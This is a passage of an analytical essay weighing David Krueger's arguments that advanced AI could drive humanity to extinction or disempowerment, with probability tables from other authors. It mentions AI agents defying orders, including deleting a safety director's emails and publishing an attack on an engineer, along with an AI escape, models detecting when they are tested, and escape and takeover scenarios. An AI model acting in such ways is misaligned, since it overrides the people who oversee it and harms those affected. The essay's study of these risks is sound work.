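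Krueger gave no new estimate in any of these reactions, and there is no sign that the escape, which fitted what he already believed, changed his old one. In March, four months before OpenAI's disclosure, Krueger (2026) declared in *Rogue AI is already here* that the debate over whether AI could turn against humans was settled, and he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. He wrote this after one AI agent had published an attack on a software engineer and another had deleted a Meta safety director's emails against her orders.

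## Why does he expect this outcome, and how strong are his reasons?

Krueger has two arguments for expecting extinction. The technical one is that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. The social one is that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI, even if no AI ever rebels. Many people who fear AI make the technical argument, but the social one sets Krueger apart from many of them, and it has become more prominent in his work since 2020.

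### The technical argument

In his testimony to the Canadian committee, Krueger attributed this ignorance to the way companies make AI. Deep learning adjusts the numbers inside a network until its output fits the training data. Developers get a system that works but don't know how it works, unlike an engineer who designs a bridge, who chooses every part and knows what it is for. Krueger said thousands of research papers over the past decade had not solved this problem.

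Testing doesn't make up for the lack of understanding. One bad result is enough to show that a system is dangerous, but good results can't show that it is safe, because tests cover only some of the situations the system will meet. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Krueger doubted that more careful engineering would fix this, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, such as having them reason step by step. A model connected to tools and other software may also do things it couldn't do alone. A company that tests its own model therefore has to anticipate what everyone who later uses it will come up with. He also told Mattila that Anthropic had been fairly sure its latest models could detect when they were being tested, so good behavior in tests might be weak evidence of safety.

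Since developers can't rely on understanding or testing, they try to give AI goals they approve of. Krueger says they can do this only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent AI to take the resources people need to survive. It could do this without hating anyone. He told Mattila that AI might, for example, build so much computing infrastructure that it heats the Earth's surface and boils the oceans.

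The claims about understanding and testing are well supported for today's AI, but Krueger's forecast that they will stay true is less certain. He told the committee not to expect any amount of investment to solve these problems in the foreseeable future, but he told Mattila that nobody knows how hard they are. Although a decade without a solution shows that the problems are hard, it doesn't show that they will still be unsolved in 2030.

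The claim that a small error could be fatal matters most and has the least evidence behind it. People already use many AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong, and they survive. But Krueger's claim is about far more powerful systems, which nobody has been able to study.

### Why powerful AI might make the Earth uninhabitable

Krueger had given a fuller version of this step in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), written with Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. The paper introduced the idea of "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humans have, and humans couldn't stop the change even if they all agreed to. Such an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent. It might be better at science than all human experts together, manipulate whole nations, or copy itself too fast for humans to stop it. Similarly,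 a virus can destroy a far smarter animal by using the animal's cells to make more viruses.

Critch and Krueger then made what they called the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most of the states the Earth could be in would kill us. An AI that transformed the planet would therefore probably wipe out humanity as a side effect, unless someone took care to prevent it. They compared this to picking a planet at random and hoping to be able to live there.

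But nobody will pick an AI at random. Companies train their systems to be useful to customers, who need breathable air. Critch and Krueger recognize that the danger depends on how much care people take, but they leave open how much would be enough. They also write that they are not trying to show that extinction is likely. Their argument gives a good reason to expect disaster from a careless deployment, but any estimate of the probability of extinction depends on how much care would be enough to prevent it.

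The Human Fragility Argument also bears on the thread Krueger shared in 2022, in which Joshua Achiam played down the chance that an AI would choose to kill people. The argument involves no such choice, because people die as a side effect. Achiam's point still has some force, because an AI with no reason to want people dead might leave them air and water if it cared about them even slightly.

### Why better alignment might not help

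Krueger suspects that intelligence can do less without data than some pessimists think. In a classic LessWrong story, an AI communicates with the outside world only by answering one yes-or-no question a day. It works out what the whole world is like from tiny rounding errors in its hardware and plans an escape. Krueger told Trazzi in January 2023 that his intuition went the other way and that researchers should test such intuitions. But he didn't find confinement very reassuring. A household robot that had never been outside might have many theories about what was out there, and a single walk could show it which were right. It might then become much more intelligent very quickly.

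In the same interview, he said that alignment would get "better and better" without becoming good enough to rule out extinction. He thought most of the risk came from companies having to choose between safety and performance when they develop or release a system, a choice that better research would not remove. Many of his colleagues, by contrast, worried that the world was doing too little safety research.

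In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a post on his blog, Krueger explains that people coined "alignment" for the problem of making an AI so faithful to your interests that you can safely delegate to it. The word can hide that problem, because an AI can be much better aligned than last year's model and still be far from faithful enough to delegate to safely.

Partial progress on alignment might even make things worse. In his December 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger described a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to use a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, so people start deploying it while it is still dangerous. His example was a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, yet the owner would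 get all the money and bear almost none of the risk.

Krueger said that if such systems exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly". If each deployment had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, it would take about 690,000 deployments for the risk to reach 50 percent. At one in a thousand, it would take only about 690, so the argument depends heavily on how dangerous each system is and how many people deploy one.

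Alignment also leaves open whose wishes the AI follows. Krueger asked his audience to imagine that everyone woke up a thousand times smarter, or that only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter. AI that obeys all its users might lead to something like anarchy, and AI that obeys only its developer would concentrate power. He and Critch had used a similar thought experiment in 2020, in which half of humanity suddenly thinks a thousand times faster, and by 2023 he was using the idea to argue that alignment isn't a solution.

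### Adopt or die

Krueger told Mattila that most of these problems are probably fundamentally social rather than technical. Many people fear that AI will ruthlessly pursue the wrong goal because its designers made a mistake. He thinks designers might also build it that way on purpose, for instance to maximize profit, because ruthless systems win. He calls the pressure on everyone else "adopt or die".

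Suppose two grocery wholesalers each have $100 million in sales and $97 million in costs, so each makes $3 million. One lets AI choose its suppliers and place its orders. The other has managers approve every order, which is slower and misses some bargains. The AI cuts the first company's costs by $2 million and the company passes the saving on to customers, so its sales fall to $98 million and its profit stays at $3 million. The second company has to match the lower prices, and its profit drops to $1 million. If the same thing happens the next year, the second company loses $1 million and has to either let AI do the ordering or go out of business.

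Everyone in this example acted reasonably, and the customers got cheaper food. But neither company can now go back to human ordering, and the one that automated first makes no more money than before. The same pressure then applies to prices, hiring and strategy. Krueger adds that shareholders could sue a company for letting humans make its decisions.

The example works only if managers cost more than they save. If they catch expensive mistakes, as they often do today, the company that keeps them will win. A law could also require human approval of every large order, which would remove the advantage of having no managers, at least until a foreign competitor arrived. So the argument holds only if AI becomes better than managers and governments fail to agree on limits.

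Competition has already eroded safety on a small scale. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Krueger discussed engineers who disabled a car's emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look too cautious next to competitors. He objected to calling this simply an accident, because he thought the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety. In another comment, he wrote that foreseeing such problems won't prevent them, because they result from social dilemmas, in which each person does what makes sense individually and everyone ends up worse off.

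### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger wrote with five others, applies this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run them, and that this reason disappears if AI can do everything people do.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Once AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere. People might at first stay comfortable while losing influence over what the economy produces. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies might stop producing things that only humans need.

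Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a harmful ideology needs human followers, and if it does them too much damage, it tends to collapse along with their community. AI could spread ideas without depending on healthy human communities. The authors' early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in other companies' AI. The authors acknowledge that Sydney has done little harm.

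Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites rentier states as evidence. These states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly.

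The authors also argue that each system's failure would make the others worse. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would protect them. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Critch and Krueger's 2020 report listed economic displacement and human enfeeblement as conditions that could lead people to deploy deadly AI. In the 2025 paper, displacement can itself be the catastrophe, even if no one deploys an AI that wrecks the planet.

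The historical evidence supports a loss of power better than it supports extinction. In a podcast episode published by Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Krueger, pointed out that the English aristocracy owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks that owning AI will be enough to stay in charge. But the aristocrats and kings didn't die out, and oil states generally keep their citizens alive. "Gradual Disempowerment" says only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", which is much weaker than Krueger's "more likely than not".

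### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' paper has society slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback loops in the paper make the problem worse, whereas Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, interpret it in different ways and organize against it. The paper already considers resistance, and argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That explains why resistance might fail, but not why it usually would. Krueger's own campaign is an example of the opposition Jedlička has in mind. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting, though, because it includes major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

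In a LessWrong discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant argued that corrigible AI, which accepts correction from the people in charge of it, would solve the problem. A wholesaler could switch off a corrigible ordering system at any time, but it would still lose money if it did so alone. People would therefore still have to agree to switch such systems off together.

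Mattila doubted that AI could take over everywhere, since poor villages and closed countries such as North Korea have resisted much older technology. Krueger replied that people who don't use AI will become easy targets for those who do. He said rich countries leave poor ones alone partly because they respect their sovereignty and partly because they are busy and not very competently run. He also said that people are currently the bottleneck in making machines, and that once robots do the mining, manufacturing and transport, they could spread much faster than any earlier technology. Mattila answered that many countries remain sovereign despite already being at an overwhelming disadvantage, and Krueger said that many of them are in effect puppet states. But people in puppet states are still alive, so his argument for extinction depends on his claim about robots.

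Mattila also asked why people couldn't pull the plug. Krueger compared this to climate change, where everyone could stop burning fossil fuels, but only by acting together against strong economic incentives. He added that the robots might belong to fifty companies, none of which looked dangerous by itself, and that AI might by then be running the government and the security forces. This reply is convincing if the danger grows slowly and companies profit along the way. It doesn't show that pulling the plug is impossible, and the halt Krueger proposes is a way of doing it early.

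Mattila suggested that democracies could share the gains, perhaps through a universal basic income. Asked whether things had to end badly, Krueger said "not necessarily" and went on to argue for a halt. The 2025 paper contains a more direct answer. If people live on state payments and no longer fund the state through taxes, it gains power over them and has less reason to listen to them. Redistribution would solve the income problem but make people more dependent on their government staying benevolent.

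### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

Krueger again says nobody knows whether scientific barriers will stall AI progress. In *AI is not inevitable* he makes a judgement about prudence, that it is unreasonable to bet everyone's life on progress stalling. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI might not need to advance very far to be dangerous, because millions of AIs no smarter than people could be a threat if they ran much of the economy and controlled weapons.

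Krueger is working for a ban on superintelligence. He cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent and thinks a ban on superintelligence could be easier, since no one has it yet. Cappelen and colleagues see more obstacles, because each country and company gains by continuing while others stop. They think accidents might change minds about AI, as the Hindenburg disaster did about airships.

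Cappelen and colleagues argue that competition may make it hard to give AI harmless goals, even though a harmless AI wouldn't have to love humanity, only to have no reason to destroy it. AI companies want workers that help one business beat another, so if an AI flew off into space and left everyone in peace, its company would build another that stayed and worked. This fits Krueger's view that competition will shape AI's goals. There is good evidence that such competition exists, but whether it would produce goals deadly to humans is a matter of judgement.

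On detection and shutdown, Krueger relies on the limits of testing and on the pressure to remove human overseers. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that small risks add up. A 0.1 percent chance of destruction each year becomes 63 percent over a thousand years, but only 1 percent over ten. Krueger expects extinction within a few years of the real AI, which would require oversight to fail quickly, so this argument gives him little support.

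Cappelen and colleagues work out the risk for several imaginary people. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a layer of protection works if the ones before it have failed. Krueger's estimate assumes there is no ban, so the last column leaves the ban out and keeps the other figures the same.

| Imaginary person | Scientific barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection and shutdown | Risk | Risk without a ban |
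|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Without a ban, someone who trusted the other three protections equally would have to give each less than about a 21 percent chance of working to reach an estimate above 50 percent. The person who puts most hope in a ban sounds the most like Krueger, and that person's estimate is 68 percent.

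Cappelen and colleagues also count it as destruction if the population collapses for thousands of years, or if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. So even a 68 percent chance of destruction wouldn't make extinction more likely than not, as Krueger believes it is, unless about three in four of these catastrophes killed everyone.
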